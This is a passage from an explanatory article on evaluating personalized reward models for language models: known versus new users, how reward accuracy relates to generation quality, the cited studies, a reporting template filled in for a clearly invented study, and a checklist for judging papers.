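| Known users in the service | Variational preference learning | Population model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.9% | 87.7% | +5.2 |
| 50% | 89.0% | 87.5% | +1.5 |
| 10% | 85.1% | 87.3% | −2.2 |

A company whose customers nearly all supplied training data would gain 5.2 points by personalizing in this way, while a fast-growing service with almost no such customers would lose 2.2 points. The two models tie when about 34% of users supplied training data. The published overall figure corresponds to the middle row, so relying on it would lead the growing service to choose the wrong model.

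The right weights also depend on the claim. If known users are 10% of the people but send half the messages, a claim about the typical message should weight known and new users equally. Customers like Chloe, who have long histories but joined after training, need a separate term with their own accuracy.

### From predicting choices to producing better responses

All of these tests measure how well a model predicts choices between existing responses. Developers usually want to use the reward model to produce better responses, and high pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

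Suppose Ana ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst. One reward model ranks them B, A, C, D. It is right on five of the six pairs, but a service that used it to choose a response would give Ana her second choice. Another model ranks them A, D, C, B. It is right on only three pairs, no better than guessing, but it ranks her favorite first.

Bose and colleagues point out a further difficulty: the people in a recorded dataset are not available to judge new responses. Researchers have therefore used substitutes, such as text those people wrote or another AI model's judgment.

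### Reward accuracy and guided writing

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, followed personalized reward models from predicting choices to writing text. They tested only new users: 31 people in the Reddit data, 139 in PRISM and 126 in a new dataset called Pref-LaMP. Each method adapted to a person's support set, and the researchers measured three things:

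1. Reward accuracy, which is the usual pairwise accuracy on the query set.
2. Policy accuracy, which uses the same comparisons but scores each response with the reward model and a language model together. For each piece of text, this score adds the language model's log-probability to the reward multiplied by a fixed weight.
3. Generation quality, for which the combined score guides the language model as it writes. In Pref-LaMP, the model writes a title for a researcher's abstract, and the measure is word overlap with the researcher's own title.

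Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Between the orderings by reward accuracy and by policy accuracy, τ was 0.08 to 0.31 on the Reddit data and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, depending on the language model. Between the orderings by reward accuracy and by title quality, τ was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.15.

The table shows results for the largest language model, which had 7 billion parameters. ROUGE-1 is on a scale from 0 to 100.

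| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 of the titles |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | 85.0% | 45.96 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 45.97 |
| LoRe, with alternating training | 85.0% | 41.07 |
| No reward model | | 45.46 |
| No reward model, eight retrieved examples in the prompt | | 48.90 |

A 19-point difference in accuracy had no effect on the titles, while two models with the same accuracy differed by almost 5 points in ROUGE-1. The ROUGE-1 gap is uncertain because the alternating version's score varied by 8.4 points between runs. Putting examples of the person's preferences in the prompt worked better than any reward model at this size, but with the smallest language model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, it worked slightly worse than no personalization.

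Rezk and colleagues show why a reward model should not be used to evaluate text it helped generate. The population model scored the titles it guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but ROUGE-1 improved by only half a point.

Several features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. In Pref-LaMP, the rejected title comes from a similar paper by someone else, so a model can often identify it by subject without knowing the author's taste. Guided writing requires scoring unfinished text, but most of these models learned from complete responses. Two reward models with very different accuracies led to nearly identical ROUGE scores, so the guidance may have had little influence on the text.

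The PRISM correlations are also noisy, because the researchers computed policy accuracy on one comparison per person. The population model's reward accuracy was 77.9% on those 139 comparisons but 64.5% on all the new users' comparisons, where the best personalized method scored 62.7%.

### Evidence for a closer link

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, argue that a better benchmark can predict response quality. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wants from an answer. An AI model wrote one response to satisfy the list and another to avoid it, and human raters confirmed that this was the main difference between the two.

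The researchers ranked six pretrained reward models by accuracy on these pairs. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model and, separately, to train that language model by reinforcement learning. Another AI model scored the results against each user's list. The table gives Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ, between the reward models' accuracy ranking and their ranking by these scores.

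| Benchmark used for the accuracy ranking | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.257 | 0.371 |
| PRISM, filtered for personal questions | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered for personal questions | 0.086 | 0.029 |

The new benchmark did better than the other two, but the evidence is weak. With six models, a random ordering would reach 0.257 about a third of the time and 0.371 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues calculate narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but there are still only six models to rank. The benchmark correctly identified the best model, which explains its high scores on measures that emphasize the top ranks. However, the model that came second in both uses was last on the benchmark, with an average accuracy of 54%.

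The same lists defined both the preferred response in the benchmark and the later quality score, which makes the two more likely to agree. None of the six reward models received any information about the users, so the experiment gives no evidence that a higher adaptation gain leads to better responses.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found weak correlations, and they used reward models differently. Rezk and colleagues used them to guide the writing piece by piece, while Ma and colleagues used them to score finished responses.

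### Choosing among 64 responses

Experiments by Ma, Zhang and Zhao indicate that scoring finished responses can improve quality when the scorer has learned the right task. An ideal selector would pick whichever of 64 responses best matched the person's own text. The researchers measured how much of the ideal selector's improvement over a single response each real selector achieved. Across nine datasets, the best of four general reward models never achieved more than 23%, while a small model trained on overlap with people's own texts achieved between 12% and 66%.

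They then tested whether the personal part of the selector mattered. On three datasets of product and business reviews, they fitted several personalized reward models, including LoRe and PAL, to each user's earlier data. Swapping in another user's fitted parameters or examples changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.0008. They attribute this to the language model having seen the user's profile when it wrote the 64 responses, so all of them were personalized before selection. A reward model could therefore have a real adaptation gain on recorded comparisons but add nothing to a service that already puts the user's history in the prompt.

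The choice of quality measure also matters. ROUGE-L and BLEU, which both measure word overlap, agreed on the best of the 64 responses in only 12% to 37% of cases.

To support a claim that a personalized reward model leads to better responses, a tester needs to generate responses with the method the service will use and have people judge them without knowing which system wrote each one. The judges should be known or new users, whichever the claim covers. The comparison responses should come from the same system with the population model in place of the personalized one.

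### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for an invented study of a writing assistant whose customers choose between two answers.

| Item | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Source | Choices by customers in one country, January to June |
| Filter | At least 40 comparisons, which 1,000 of 4,000 customers had |
| Users | 600 known, 100 for validation, 300 new, assigned at random |
| Budgets | 20 training comparisons per known user; 0, 10 or 20 support comparisons per new user |
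| Support sampling | Each new user's earliest comparisons, in order |
| Scored comparisons | Each person's latest 20, from conversations that the model did not learn from |
| Population model | Same features, loss and training comparisons as the personalized model, without names |
| Tuning | 24 combinations of settings for each model, chosen on the validation users |
| Accuracy | Mean over users, with 95% margins from each user's difference between the two models |

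The study should report both accuracies at each budget, with the starting model included to show the shared gain.

| Users | Comparisons per user | Starting model | Population model | Personalized model | Adaptation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 20 | 61.0% | 66.0% | 68.5% | +2.5 ± 0.8 |
| New | 0 | 60.8% | 65.5% | 65.4% | −0.1 ± 0.5 |
| New | 10 | 60.8% | 65.5% | 66.3% | +0.8 ± 1.2 |
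| New | 20 | 60.8% | 65.5% | 67.1% | +1.6 ± 1.2 |

The developer can claim that the personalized model predicts choices better than the population model does, both for known users and for newcomers after 20 comparisons. The result for newcomers after ten comparisons is too uncertain to support that claim. If nine in ten users were newcomers with ten comparisons each, the expected gain would be 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 1.0 point, with a margin of about 1.1. The study doesn't cover people in other countries, choices made long after June, the quality of new responses, or the three quarters of customers whom the filter removed.

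### Questions for judging a paper

- Does "unseen" refer to people or to prompts? If it refers to people, how many comparisons did each one supply before scoring, and were they the person's first?
- What share of the original users passed the filters, and would the service's users pass them?
- Did real people make the choices, or did a program or language model simulate them?
- Did the population model have the same features, loss and tuning as the personalized one, and did it beat the pretrained model it started from?
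- Is the adaptation gain larger than its uncertainty across users?
- Does the gain disappear when each person gets someone else's weights?
- Does the paper give separate results for known and new users? If it gives only an average, what weights does it use?
- If the paper claims better responses, who or what judged them, and did the same reward model help to write them?
- Has another group reproduced the result? In December 2025, 11 months before Eldagla and colleagues published their correction, Rezk and colleagues noted that LoRe's released code did not reproduce its PRISM results because of problems in preparing the data.
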